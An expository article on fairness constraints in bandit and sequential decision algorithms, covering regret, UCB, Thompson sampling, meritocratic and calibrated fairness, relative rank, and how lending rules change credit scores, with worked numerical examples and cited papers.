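# Fairness in bandit and sequential decision algorithms, and what it costs in reward

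## What a bandit algorithm does and whom it can treat unfairly

A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, observes the result of that option only, and uses the result to choose better later. Websites use these algorithms to pick headlines and advertisements, and the idea goes back to a 1933 proposal for clinical trials. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts can learn about each one only by playing it. Fairness becomes an issue when the options, or the people the choices affect, are loan applicants, job seekers, sellers or patients. An algorithm that earns the highest possible total reward can still turn some of these people away nearly every time, serve them badly, or expose them to worse outcomes while it learns. Rules that prevent this often lower the total reward.

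### The bandit problem

For example, a mental health service might send each user one of two messages, A or B, to encourage a reply. Overall, 30% of users would reply to A and 20% to B, but nobody at the service knows those rates at the start. Each message is an *arm*, an option the algorithm can pick, and each decision is a *round*. The *reward* is the number the algorithm is designed to maximize, here 1 for a reply and 0 for no reply. A reply is a proxy reward, an easily recorded substitute for the recovery that the service cares about.

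The algorithm records a reward only for the arm it picked. If a user gets A and doesn't respond, the algorithm can't tell whether the user would have responded to B. Similarly, a bank cannot see whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, as Chouldechova and Roth (2018) point out in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*. A bandit algorithm therefore has to do some *exploration*, which means choosing an option that may not be the best in order to learn about it.

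Exploration costs reward, and *regret* measures the cost. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines regret over T rounds as

$$R(T) = \mu^{*} \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

where $\mu(a_t)$ is the mean reward of the arm chosen in round t and $\mu^{*}$ is the mean reward of the best arm. Sending A to 1,000 users yields 300 replies on average. Alternating A and B yields 250, a regret of 50. Each B adds 0.1 to the regret, and each A adds nothing.

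*Context* is what the algorithm knows about the person or the options before it chooses. Suppose four users in five are young. Young users reply to A 35% of the time and to B 15%, while older users reply to A 10% of the time and to B 40%. The overall rates are still 30% and 20%. An algorithm without context will settle on A, and from then on its regret by the formula above is zero, even though older users would reply to B four times as often. An algorithm that knows each user's age can learn a *policy*, a rule that maps contexts to arms. Sending A to young users and B to older users raises the average reply rate to 36%.

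All of this assumes that the reply rates stay constant. Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, warn that this assumption typically fails in programmes that try to change behaviour. One remedy they describe is to learn only from recent rewards. When the arms change state whether or not the algorithm picks them, as patients do, researchers call the problem a restless bandit.

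### Two standard algorithms

The obvious method, called greedy, always picks the arm with the best record so far, but it can get stuck on a worse arm. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) simulated three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the greedy algorithm did not always end up on the best one. If the 0.7 arm succeeds on its first two trials, its estimate rises above 0.5, the starting estimate for the untried arms. The algorithm then keeps picking it, its estimate settles near 0.7, and the algorithm never tries the better arms.

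The *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, avoids the trap by scoring each arm optimistically. In Slivkins's version the algorithm tries every arm once. Before each later round it computes a score for every arm,

$$\text{average reward so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log T}{n}}$$

where n is the number of times it has picked that arm and T is the total number of rounds. It picks the arm with the highest score, records the reward and updates that arm's average and count. The square root is a margin for uncertainty, wide for an arm with few trials and narrower with each new one.

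If T = 10,000 and the algorithm has sent each message 100 times, with 30 replies to A and 20 to B, the margin is 0.43 for both, so A scores 0.73 and B scores 0.63. The algorithm then sends A until A's margin has narrowed enough to bring its score down to 0.63, which takes about 70 more messages if A's average holds. Then B gets another turn. B's turns become rarer over time. If the averages stay at the true rates, B receives about 880 of the 10,000 messages, and in a run of a million it receives about 2,500, or 0.25%. More generally, Slivkins proves that, with high probability, UCB picks an arm whose mean reward is Δ below the best no more than about 8 log T / Δ² times.

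*Thompson sampling* picks each arm with a probability equal to the chance, given the record so far, that it is the best arm. For yes-or-no rewards, Russo and colleagues give each arm two counts, α and β, which both start at 1. In each round, the algorithm draws one random number per arm from a beta distribution with those counts. This distribution covers the possible success rates from 0 to 1, is centred near α/(α+β), and gets narrower as the counts grow. The algorithm picks the arm with the largest draw, then adds 1 to that arm's α after a success or to its β after a failure.

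After 20 messages of each kind, with 6 replies to A and 4 to B, the algorithm still sends B about one time in four. After 100 of each, with 30 and 20 replies, it sends B about one time in 20, and after 500 of each, with 150 and 100 replies, less than once in a thousand. The algorithm keeps trying an arm that looks worse because it is uncertain about that arm's success rate. In an example from Russo and colleagues, one arm has an estimated success rate of 0.6 and two others have estimates of 0.4. The algorithm has tried one of the weaker arms a thousand times and the other only a handful of times. It now picks the less-tried one 18% of the time and the other almost never.

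Both algorithms end up choosing the better arm almost every time, even when its reward is only modestly higher. B is two-thirds as good as A but accounts for almost none of the messages sent. This does no harm to a message, but the arms could also be groups of people. If they were groups of borrowers who repay 90% and 80% of the time, the gap would again be 0.1, and UCB would almost stop lending to the second group, even though most of its members repay.

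A good algorithm also cannot give up exploration altogether. In *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018) prove that any algorithm whose regret grows clearly more slowly than T, whatever the reward rates are, must on average try every arm a number of times that grows at least in proportion to log T. Some people will therefore always get the worse option, because the algorithm has to try it to establish that it is worse.

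### Three questions about fairness

Researchers use "fair" in several senses when they write about bandits. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) sorts earlier work by whether it seeks fairness among arms, people, rounds or objectives. For decisions about people, three questions matter most.

Fairness in choosing arms matters when the arms are people or belong to people, such as applicants for a loan or sellers who compete for a place on a page. Chouldechova and Roth summarise one rule, that an algorithm should never favour a less qualified individual over a more qualified one. Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2019), in *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection*, divide the arms into protected groups and require that every group have the same probability of selection, or a probability in proportion to its size. Chen, Modi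 and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, set a minimum rate at which each person receives a task or a resource. *On the Low-Complexity of Fair Learning for Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit* (2025) sets a minimum average reward for each arm. These rules can conflict. Where groups differ in expected reward, giving every group an equal chance will sometimes mean passing over a better arm, which the rule about qualifications forbids.

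A bandit algorithm can be unfair to the people it serves, like the older users who kept getting message A. *Achieving User-Side Fairness in Contextual Bandits* (2020) measures the gap between the mean rewards of two groups of users and adds a correction to each arm's UCB score, so that the algorithm is more likely to choose arms that narrow the gap. However, the gap can be zero when both groups are served equally badly. *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) guards against this by entitling each person to a set fraction of the reward that their own best arm would give. The sum of the shortfalls is called fairness regret.

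With a fraction of one half, older users are guaranteed a 20% reply rate, because their best message gets 40%, and young users are guaranteed 17.5%. If the algorithm cannot see age and must use one mixture for everybody, it has to send B at least a third of the time. At one third, older users reply 20% of the time and young users about 28%.

An algorithm may treat everyone well in the end but learn to do so at the expense of a few people. Chouldechova and Roth see two ethical problems with exploration. One is that a particular part of the population may bear most of the burden. The other comes from exploring too little. If doctors think it wrong to give any patient a treatment they believe inferior, learning slows, and the delay may harm others.

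Group size alone can make the burden uneven. The number of trials that UCB needs to rule out a weaker arm depends mainly on the gap in reward and hardly at all on the number of people. If the service learned separately for young and old users, and the gap between messages were the same for both, the trials would take up a much larger share of the older users' rounds, because there are only a quarter as many of them. Pooling the groups' data can help or harm the smaller one. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) compares a minority's regret when an algorithm serves everyone with its regret when the same algorithm serves the minority alone. In one constructed case, under a standard contextual version of UCB, the minority's regret was constant when it was served alone but grew like √T when the majority was served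 too. In a slight variation of the case, the majority's presence helped by as much. The paper also proves that no algorithm can come close to the better of the two outcomes in every case. The cases are stylised, and the harm nearly vanishes when people's contexts vary enough for an algorithm to learn without deliberate exploration.

Others may benefit from exploration without bearing its losses. Jung and colleagues show that when one decision maker can learn by watching another explore, the observer's regret stops growing, while the explorer's regret grows with log T. A clinic that reads another clinic's results is in the observer's position, and so, roughly, are patients who arrive late in a trial.

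### Three ways to add up benefits

Fairness among people also depends on how one combines their benefits into a single score. If one policy gives two people benefits of 1 and 9, and another gives them 4 and 4, the first policy scores higher when the benefits are added and the second scores higher when they are multiplied.

| Benefits | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
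| 4 and 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

The first policy has the higher sum, while the second has the higher product and the higher minimum. Ranking policies by the sum reflects the utilitarian view that a unit of benefit counts the same whoever receives it. The product is called *Nash welfare*, after the mathematician John Nash. Under this measure, equal proportional gains count equally, so doubling a small benefit is worth as much as doubling a large one. Ranking by the minimum reflects the Rawlsian view, named after the philosopher John Rawls, that an arrangement is as good as the position of whoever is worst off in it.

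The product and the minimum can rank policies differently when a small loss to one person brings a large gain to another. A policy that gives two people 3 and 9 has a higher product than one that gives them 4 and 4 (27 against 16), but a lower minimum (3 against 4). Many researchers use the geometric mean in place of the product (for two people, the square root of the product). Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022) note in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* that the geometric mean always lies between the minimum and the ordinary average. For 1 and 9, the minimum is 1, the geometric mean is 3 and the average is 5. All three belong to a family of functions called the p-means.

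For a fixed group of people with stable reward rates, the same policy maximizes both the product and the geometric mean of their benefits, but the two measures scale differently. Halving everyone's benefit in a group of ten halves the geometric mean but reduces the product to about a thousandth of its original value.

### The price of fairness

The *price of fairness* is the reward given up to meet a fairness condition. The term has two meanings, which give different numbers. Lost reward is the difference between the best total reward possible without the condition and the best possible under it, if the reward rates were known. Requiring that B go out a third of the time lowers the average reply rate from 30% to 26.7%, which loses about 333 replies over 10,000 rounds. Extra regret compares two algorithms that both have to learn the rates. Ordinary UCB sends B about 880 times in 10,000 rounds,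 for a regret of 88. An algorithm under the one-third rule sends it about 3,333 times, for a regret of 333, so the extra regret is about 245. This is smaller than the lost reward because the required Bs also serve as exploration.

The reward lost to fairness also depends on the information available to the algorithm. Once that includes age, the algorithm sends everyone the message that suits them, so the guarantee holds without intervention and no reward is lost.

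A fair objective can also be slower to learn. Earlier algorithms that aimed to maximize the product of people's benefits reached a regret of order √T. Zhang and colleagues show that with the geometric mean of N people's benefits, the best possible rate is $T^{(N-1)/N}$. For ten people this is $T^{0.9}$, which grows almost as fast as T. The two regrets are in different units, so only their growth is comparable. Learning is slower because the geometric mean is extremely steep near zero, so a tiny error in estimating the benefit of someone who gets almost nothing makes a large error in the score.

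Their regret, like that in much of the work on fair bandits, is measured against the best policy under the fair objective, so it leaves out the reward lost by adopting that objective. An algorithm that used the one-third mixture from the start would have no regret by this measure but would collect 333 fewer replies than one that always sent A.

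## Loan applicants and the rule never to favour the weaker one

Suppose a lender can make one loan a day, and each day one person applies from each of several populations. The lender starts out knowing nothing about who repays and learns only from the loans it makes. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) studied such choices in *Fairness in Learning*. They proposed a rule, which Chouldechova and Roth summarise as never favouring a less qualified person over a more qualified one, and worked out how much this rule slows learning.

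### The rule

In this model, each population is an arm and each application is a context. Each population has its own unknown function that maps an application to an expected reward, here the chance of repaying. The functions differ because the same fact can mean different things in different populations. For example, a high test score may predict less about students from a wealthy population that pays for tutors. An applicant's *merit* is their expected reward.

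An algorithm is *δ-fair* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in every round t and for every pair of applicants i and j:

$$p_i^t > p_j^t \quad \text{only if} \quad f_i(x_i^t) > f_j(x_j^t)$$

Here $p_i^t$ is the probability that the algorithm chooses applicant i in round t, given everything it has recorded so far, $x_i^t$ is the application, and $f_i$ is the function for population i. The small number δ, such as 0.05, allows for a run of bad luck that could make the weaker of two applicants look stronger. The algorithm must meet the condition for any true functions and any applicants. Researchers call this condition *meritocratic fairness*.

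Applicants with equal merit, meaning equal expected reward, must get equal chances. The rule applies to individual applicants. A population that repays less often on average may get fewer loans, but on a day when its applicant is the strongest, the lender cannot give anyone else a better chance. In a follow-up, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) describe the rule as a minimal guarantee, because it forbids favouring a worse option but does not require favouring a better one. A lender that drew lots every day would satisfy the rule but earn only what the average applicant brings in.

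### Why the rule slows learning

A lender that knew every applicant's chance of repaying would do best by lending to the strongest one and drawing lots in a tie. This policy never favours a weaker applicant, so the rule does not reduce the reward such a lender can expect.

Fairness reduces reward because the algorithm has to act before it knows which applicant is stronger. Whenever UCB picks an applicant who looks worse, that applicant is certain to get the loan and the others have no chance. If that applicant really is weaker, UCB has broken the rule. Favouring the applicant with the better record is no safer when the record is short. A fair algorithm has to give two applicants equal chances until it can tell from the data, with confidence 1 − δ, which of them is stronger.

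Joseph and colleagues simulated the harm in their follow-up. Ten applicants arrived in each of 10,000 rounds, and a version of UCB accepted everyone who might plausibly bring a positive reward. They counted an applicant as mistreated if the algorithm rejected that person but accepted someone of lower expected quality in the same round. On average, it mistreated nearly 400 people, or about 0.4% of applicants. In a second simulation, 80% to 95% of applicants came from one population, and its members were more likely to be mistreated than the minority because UCB's allowance for uncertainty favours unfamiliar applicants.

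### Chained intervals

FairBandits, the algorithm that Joseph and colleagues propose, handles a simpler case in which the lender has sorted applicants into k categories and cannot tell members of a category apart. Each category then has one fixed but unknown repayment rate. For every category the algorithm keeps a confidence interval,

$$\text{average repayment so far} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln\left((\pi t)^2/3\delta\right)}{2n}}$$

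where t is the round, n is the number of loans to that category and π is the usual 3.14. In each round it finds the category whose interval reaches highest. It links any two categories whose intervals overlap, and it treats categories as *chained* if a series of links connects them. It then chooses at random, with equal probability, among all the categories chained to the highest one. It drops the others for good, because the data show that their rates are lower.

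Suppose the repayment rates of three categories, X, Y and Z, have intervals of 0.70 to 0.90, 0.55 to 0.75 and 0.40 to 0.60. The data already show that X repays more often than Z. But X and Y could both have a rate of 0.72, so the rule requires equal chances for them. Y and Z could both have a rate of 0.58, so they need equal chances too. All three chances are therefore equal, and the algorithm has to lend to Z as often as to X.

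With δ = 0.05, the formula gives intervals of this width after about 1,000 loans to each category. If the averages stay at 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50, the three intervals no longer overlap after about 1,900 loans to each, and from then on the algorithm lends only to X. By that time it has collected about 860 fewer repayments than a lender that chose X from the start. Slivkins's version of UCB would collect about 120 fewer than that lender over 10,000 rounds. Category Y causes much of the delay, because without it the algorithm could have dropped Z after about 390 loans each to X and Z.

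### Why the cost grows with the cube of the number of categories

For δ below 1/√T, Joseph and colleagues prove that the regret of FairBandits over T rounds is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{k^3 \, T \, \ln(Tk/\delta)}$$

Without the rule, the best achievable regret is of order √(kT). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss per round starts to shrink after about k³ rounds under the rule, compared with about k rounds without it. With k = 10 categories, that is 1,000 rounds instead of 10, and with k = 100 it is a million instead of 100.

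The k³ comes from the chains of intervals. While all k categories remain in play, each is chosen about once every k rounds. After t rounds, each has about t/k observations and an interval roughly √(k/t) wide. A chain can run through k such intervals, so the weakest category in play may be as much as k√(k/t), or √(k³/t), below the best. The loss in a single round can't exceed 1, so this limit is uninformative until t passes k³.

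No algorithm that obeys the rule can avoid this delay in every case. Joseph and colleagues prove this with a series of categories in which neighbours have similar repayment rates. With ten categories, a coin toss sets the first category's rate at 36.7% or 40%, another sets the second's at 40% or 43.3%, and so on up to the tenth, at 66.7% or 70%. Any two neighbours have the same rate with probability one quarter.

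A δ-fair algorithm has to obey the rule for every possible set of rates, so it must also obey it on average over these coin tosses. Given the loans so far, Bayes' rule gives the probability that two neighbours are tied. If the algorithm gives them different chances of a loan while a tie is still too likely, it breaks the rule with probability greater than δ. So it has to treat neighbours alike until the data make it nearly certain that they are not tied.

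The two possible rates for a category differ by only 1/(3k), and telling them apart takes on the order of k² ln(1/δ) observations. Until then, the algorithm can't rule out that neighbouring categories have equal rates, so it must give every category the same chance. It therefore sees a result from any one category only once in k rounds on average, and needs about k³ ln(1/δ) rounds to tell the rates apart. During that time, with ten categories, it earns about 0.53 a round, while the best category would earn at least 0.67. The bound still holds if the rule demands only equal chances for people of equal merit.

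This is a worst case, and categories with widely spaced rates separate much sooner. But the follow-up shows that the chain may never break if the options form a continuum. If the options lie on a circle and the reward is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, each point is always too close to its neighbours to rank. The chain then runs all the way round, so a fair algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T.

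### Algorithms that can answer "I don't know"

Real loan applications contain many facts about a person, and the reward lost by following the rule depends on how those facts determine repayment. Joseph and colleagues analyse this relationship using a model called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows". For each new case, a KWIK learner must either predict the expected reward to within a small error ε or answer "I don't know". It sees the outcome only when it answers "I don't know". Its KWIK bound is the greatest number of times it may have to give that answer.

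A lender can build a fair algorithm from KWIK learners by running one for each population. If any learner outputs "I don't know" for that day's applicant, the lender chooses at random among all the applicants. Otherwise, it puts an interval of ±ε around each prediction and applies the chaining rule. A small KWIK bound means few days of random choice, and therefore low regret.

The conversion also works in reverse, so a researcher can use a fair lender with low regret to predict the value of a new case. The researcher offers the lender a choice between that case and a dummy applicant, whose expected reward the researcher can set to 0, ε, 2ε and so on up to 1. A fair lender favours one of the two only if it is worth more, so the new case's value lies near the setting at which the lender's preference flips. If the lender gives both equal chances at two or more settings, the researcher answers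 "I don't know". The lender loses reward at one or more of those settings by giving equal chances, so a lender with low regret cannot produce this answer often.

When expected reward is a weighted sum of d recorded features, as in ordinary linear regression, known KWIK learners give a fair algorithm whose regret grows no faster than $T^{4/5}$. The follow-up improves this to √T. For two populations and ten features, the guarantee becomes informative after roughly 1,600 rounds instead of 64,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. The follow-up also drops some unrealistic assumptions of the original model. Any number of people may apply from any population, the lender may accept several of them, and the algorithm works without data on who belongs to which group.

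Conjunctions, where an unknown list of yes-or-no conditions must all hold, are far harder. For example, an applicant might repay only if they have a college degree, a clean driving history and no earlier default. Without the rule, an algorithm can start by assuming that every recorded feature is necessary, and drop a feature whenever someone without it repays. Its regret is at most of order k²d, but it passes over good applicants who lack a feature it has not yet dropped, which the rule forbids. Joseph and colleagues prove that, for δ below 1/(2T), the regret of any fair algorithm is of order $2^d$ in the worst case. With two populations and 20 features, k²d is 80 and $2^d$ is about a million.

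The gap is so large because a lender learns very little about a conjunction from defaults. Suppose people apply in order of how many conditions they meet, starting with the fewest, and everyone so far has defaulted. The next applicant meets a set of conditions that no earlier applicant met in full. This person will repay if exactly those conditions matter but default if all d conditions matter, and the record is consistent with both. The same is true for every combination except the complete list.

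### Whether a slightly better group should always win

Once the intervals have separated, FairBandits lends to the best group every time. Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, object that a group with a slightly higher average can then be chosen in every round, even though a given member may be worse than someone in another group. They also object that the rule permits a random choice even when one group is much better than the rest.

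Their answer to narrow wins is *smooth fairness*, which requires similar chances for groups with similar reward distributions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every pair of arms in every round must satisfy

$$D(p_i, p_j) \le \varepsilon_1 \, D(r_i, r_j) + \varepsilon_2$$

where D measures the difference between two distributions, $r_i$ is the reward distribution of arm i, and ε₁ and ε₂ set how strict the condition is. For yes-or-no outcomes, the measure that Liu and colleagues mostly use is simply the difference between two probabilities. Take again the two groups of borrowers who repay 90% and 80% of the time. With ε₁ = 2 and ε₂ = 0, their chances of a loan may differ by at most 0.2, so when the lender chooses between these two groups the better one can receive at most 60% of the loans, rather than nearly all of them as under UCB.

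An even split always passes this test, so smooth fairness alone guarantees the stronger group no advantage. Liu and colleagues therefore add *calibrated fairness*, which requires an arm's chance of selection to equal the probability that its reward would be the highest in that round, with ties split evenly. Under this rule, the lender would choose the stronger group of borrowers 55% of the time and the weaker group 45%. The overall repayment rate would be 85.5%, compared with 90% for a lender that always chose the stronger group.

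Their own example has a sharper contrast. Arm 1 always pays 1. Arm 2 pays 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so it averages 0.8. Under the 2016 rule, arm 1 may win every round. Arm 2 would pay more in 40% of rounds, however, so calibration demands a split of 60 to 40. The expected reward falls from 1.0 to

$$0.6 \times 1.0 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.92$$

Reward falls because the algorithm cannot predict which rounds will be good for arm 2. If it could, the same 60/40 split would give a reward of 1.4.

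No algorithm can be calibrated while it is still learning the rewards, so Liu and colleagues measure how far it falls short. Their *fairness regret* is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\left(P^{*}(i) - p_i^t,\, 0\right)\right]$$

where $P^{*}(i)$ is the probability that arm i's reward is the highest. Always choosing arm 1 in the example adds 0.4 in every round. For yes-or-no rewards, they propose an algorithm that tries each arm a set number of times and then follows a variant of Thompson sampling. The variant draws a success rate for each arm, uses it to simulate a reward, and picks the arm with the highest simulated reward. Its fairness regret grows no faster than $(kT)^{2/3}$, apart from logarithms, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

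A lender under the 2016 rule loses reward only while it learns, whereas under calibration it loses 0.08 a round in the example for as long as it operates, so its ordinary regret grows in proportion to T. Whether this loss is justified depends partly on how much applications reveal. Liu and colleagues accept that their objection to narrow wins disappears if applications reveal each person's quality completely, because the 2016 rule then compares individuals. Applications rarely reveal that much, and a rule that uses only averages judges many people by the record of others like them. A related approach gives each arm a share of the rounds, called its exposure, in proportion to its merit.

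### Fairness in every context that could arise

The 2016 rule protects only the people who apply. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, impose the condition on every context that could arise, in every round, so that an algorithm cannot hide unfair treatment in rare cases. Their arms are fixed, such as the creators on a video platform, and one context, such as a viewer, arrives at random in each round. When expected reward is linear in the context and δ is of order 1/T, they prove that the condition makes regret of order log² T unavoidable, whereas regret of order log T is possible without it. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, log² T is about 85 and log T is about 9.

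The extra logarithm comes from what Zhang and Wang call a "Fairness-Induced Confusion Zone", the set of contexts in which the algorithm cannot yet rank two arms. After t rounds, an algorithm that must be almost certain of its rankings can detect differences in reward down to about √(log T / t), and it has to randomize when the arms are closer than that. Such contexts occur with probability about √(log T / t), and randomizing in one loses up to about the same amount of reward, so the expected loss per round is about log T / t. Summed over T rounds, this gives about (log T)². An algorithm without the fairness condition can act on its best estimate, whose typical error is about 1/√t, and the same sum gives about log T.

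This loss is far smaller than k³ rounds because Zhang and Wang exclude the hardest cases. They assume that each arm is clearly the best for some contexts, that near ties are rare, and that the number of arms stays fixed as T grows. The ladder in the earlier proof violates these conditions. In a simulation with ten arms and 5,000 rounds, Zhang and Wang's fair algorithm had regret on the same scale as standard algorithms and made far fewer unfair decisions.

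Zhang and Wang also show that regret can fail to reveal unfairness when somebody tampers with the reward records. In one example, two arms are equally good over part of the range of contexts, and an attacker alters a small number of early rewards there. The algorithm then favours one arm over its equal in a constant share of all rounds. Its regret stays at the same order because choosing either arm loses no expected reward, so a platform that monitored only total reward would miss the problem. They propose exploring for longer and requiring stronger evidence, which in the linear case adds regret in proportion to the amount of tampering.

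### When repayment is a biased measure of merit

Reward records can be wrong even without an attacker. Suppose a lender has charged one population higher interest for the same loan. Members of that population will default more often, and the algorithm will estimate that they have less merit. A fair algorithm can then lend to others every time, but under the rule it cannot give the disadvantaged applicants the better chance they might deserve. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge in their follow-up that the rule does not correct for past inequities or biased data. The rule assumes that some accurate function links an application to true quality, and it protects a person's place in the ranking by expected reward, whether or not that ranking is just.

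Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022), in *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, reply by changing the measure of merit. They compare each candidate with others from the same group, because rewards may not be comparable between groups. Discrimination may have lowered one group's rewards, or the groups may do different work, as when a university hires across disciplines whose citation counts cannot sensibly be compared. A candidate's *relative rank* is the share of his or her own group with an equal or lower expected reward, and a fair policy always chooses the candidate with the highest relative rank. It would choose an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying who ranks above 90% of her group over one with an 80% chance who ranks above 60% of his, which the 2016 rule forbids.

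Relative rank has its own regret, which sums the gap in rank between the candidate a fair policy would choose and the one the algorithm chose:

$$R_F(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ F_{a_t^{*}}\!\left(r_{t,a_t^{*}}\right) - F_{a_t}\!\left(r_{t,a_t}\right) \right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the algorithm's choice, $a_t^{*}$ is the fair one, r is a candidate's expected reward and F turns it into a rank within the group. The algorithm uses the older half of its records to estimate how features determine reward. It applies that estimate to the candidates in the newer half to estimate each group's reward distribution, then picks the candidate with the highest estimated rank. If candidates from different groups are independent and rewards vary continuously, the top rank is equally likely to come from any group. The algorithm therefore chooses every group equally often and needs no separate exploration. Apart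 from logarithmic factors and a fixed initial term, its regret in rank grows like √(dT).

The ordinary regret of choosing by relative rank, however, grows in proportion to T whenever the groups' rewards have different distributions. Suppose that applicants' chances of repaying are spread evenly from 20% to 100% in one group and from 0% to 80% in another, and that each day a lender chooses between one applicant from each group. If it always picked the likelier repayer, 65.6% of its loans would be repaid and 28% would go to the lower group. Choosing by relative rank would give each group half of the loans, but 63.3% would be repaid, or about two fewer in every hundred. Drawing lots would also give each group half, but only 50% would be repaid.

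Grazzi and colleagues tested the approach on US census records in a simulated hiring problem. In each round they drew ten candidates from the six largest ethnic groups and used estimated income as the reward. Their algorithm selected about the same percentage of candidates from every group and earned more reward than random choice. Algorithms that optimised only for income selected smaller percentages from four of the six groups.

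Relative rank corrects a bias only if the bias affects a whole group without changing the order within it. If higher interest fell mainly on a group's poorest members, they would still rank too low within the group. The lender also has to record everyone's group and use it in the decision, which the 2016 rule does not require. And if the groups really do differ in repayment, a lender choosing by relative rank will make more loans to people who will default, which may leave them worse placed the next time they apply.

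## Lending when each decision changes the next applicants

The lenders described so far learn about applicants without changing them, but a real loan also changes the borrower's credit score. Repaying raises the score, while defaulting lowers it and may make it harder to borrow again. A lender's decisions therefore affect who can borrow later, and a rule that looks fair when it is applied can leave a group worse off over time.

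### From a bandit to a Markov decision process

The standard model for such problems is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It adds a *state* to the bandit problem, here the borrower's credit score. At each step the lender sees the state, chooses to lend or refuse (the action), and receives a reward. The borrower then moves to a new state. The *transition* probabilities give the chance of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action.

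Because an action affects later rewards, the lender tries to maximize its *long-run return*,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The long-run value of an action, written $Q^{*}(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards.

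Suppose a lender earns 1 when a borrower repays and loses 4 when one defaults. Borrowers with a low score repay 78% of the time and those with a high score 95%. Repayment moves a borrower to the high score, default moves them to the low one, and refusal changes nothing. A loan to a low-score borrower loses 0.10 on average, so a bandit algorithm that maximizes only immediate reward would refuse it. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, lending now has a long-run value of 6.0, compared with 5.4 for refusing today and lending from tomorrow. Lending now is better because most of these borrowers repay and become profitable customers.

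### Ranking options by long-run value

Under meritocratic fairness, the rule against favouring a weaker option, immediate reward determines merit. The lender in this example could not favour that first loan over refusal. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use long-run value instead. The condition otherwise keeps its form. In every state and for every pair of actions a and b, it requires

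$$Q^{*}(s,a) \ge Q^{*}(s,b) \;\Rightarrow\; p_t(s,a) \ge p_t(s,b)$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the algorithm's probability of choosing a. The actions stand for choices among people, such as which population to lend to. There is always an optimal policy that obeys the rule, so the loss again comes from learning.

This loss can be very large. In the worst case that Jabbari and colleagues construct, n states form a row, and one action moves the algorithm forward a state while the other returns it to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. If the last state gives 0.5, both actions have equal value in every state, and under the rule the algorithm must choose them with equal probability. It can't rule this out until it reaches the last state, so it has to choose at random at every step. With 20 states it needs 19 forward moves in a row, which takes about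 a million steps on average. Without the rule, it could get there in 19. If there are k actions and only one leads forward, the number of steps is of order $k^n$.

A lender would face such a chain if a new district became profitable only after many consecutive rounds of lending there. A single interruption would be this harmful in few real markets, but the example shows how the rule blocks any plan whose benefit comes only at the end.

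Jabbari and colleagues try two relaxations. The first lets the algorithm favour a worse action by a small probability, but this does not remove the exponential growth. The second, *approximate-action fairness*, works better. It lets the algorithm favour a worse action whose long-run value is within α of the better one's. Their algorithm, Fair-E³, tries random sequences of actions from each state until it can estimate every action's long-run value. It then discards actions that fall more than α below the best and plans with the rest.

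The number of steps that Fair-E³ needs for a near-optimal return grows polynomially with the number of states but exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), and Jabbari and colleagues prove that no algorithm under this rule can avoid the exponential growth. With two actions, $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$ is about 1,000 when γ = 0.9 and about $10^{30}$ when γ = 0.99, so the relaxation does little for a lender that plans far ahead. The relaxation also no longer guarantees two equally good options the same chance of being chosen, because the algorithm may always choose the same one.

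Both versions of the rule rank people by the lender's return. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) object in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* that such a rule is not necessarily fair from the point of view of the people it affects.

### Equal approval rates and falling credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, measure what lending does to the borrowers. In their one-step model, a bank sets a credit-score cut-off for each of two groups and makes its loans, and the borrowers' scores then rise or fall. The average change in the score of group j is

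$$\Delta\mu_j = \sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

where $\pi_j(x)$ is the share of the group with score x, $\tau_j(x)$ is the probability that the bank lends to a member with that score, and Δ(x) is the expected change in score from a loan. The bank maximizes profit, either freely or under one of two conditions. *Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates in both groups. *Equal opportunity* requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay.

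In simulations where repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default removes 150, a loan raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment needs that chance to be above 80% to expect a profit.

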